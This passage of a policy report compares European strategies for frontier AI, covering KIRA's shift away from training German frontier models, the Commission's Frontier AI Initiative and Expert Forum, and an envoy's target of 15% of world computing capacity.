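*Europe 2031* is closer to Caudron's position than it first appears, because it also considers it unlikely that Europe can still compete in large language models. It calls for chips, a coalition and strength in robotics, which would give Europe something to trade for access. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* covers a European frontier model but likewise concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign ones, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. The main disagreement with Caudron is over whether Europe needs to spend €1.3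 trillion to deter foreign suppliers from cutting it off.

This is a clear change from KIRA's September 2025 study, which favoured having Germany train frontier models itself. The three people who wrote it also helped lead the work on the 2026 strategy. The most likely reason is the rising cost of frontier AI, though the involvement of a larger group with other views may have played a part.

The Commission is still pursuing European frontier models. It is preparing a Frontier AI Initiative and has set up an Expert Forum on Frontier AI to advise it. The Forum first met in April 2026, and its report came out on 15 July. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* describes the members as experts from AI developers, industry, investors, research and think tanks, alongside government representatives. KIRA would fit that description, but there is no confirmation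 that Privitera or Fox had a seat, and their speaker biographies do not mention one.

On 30 November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI presented a blueprint, covered in EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), that calls for 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, the same target as in the September strategy. The envoy may have taken the figure from that strategy. But 15% is also close to the EU's share of the world economy, so it is an obvious target for anyone who thinks Europe should have its fair share of computing capacity.
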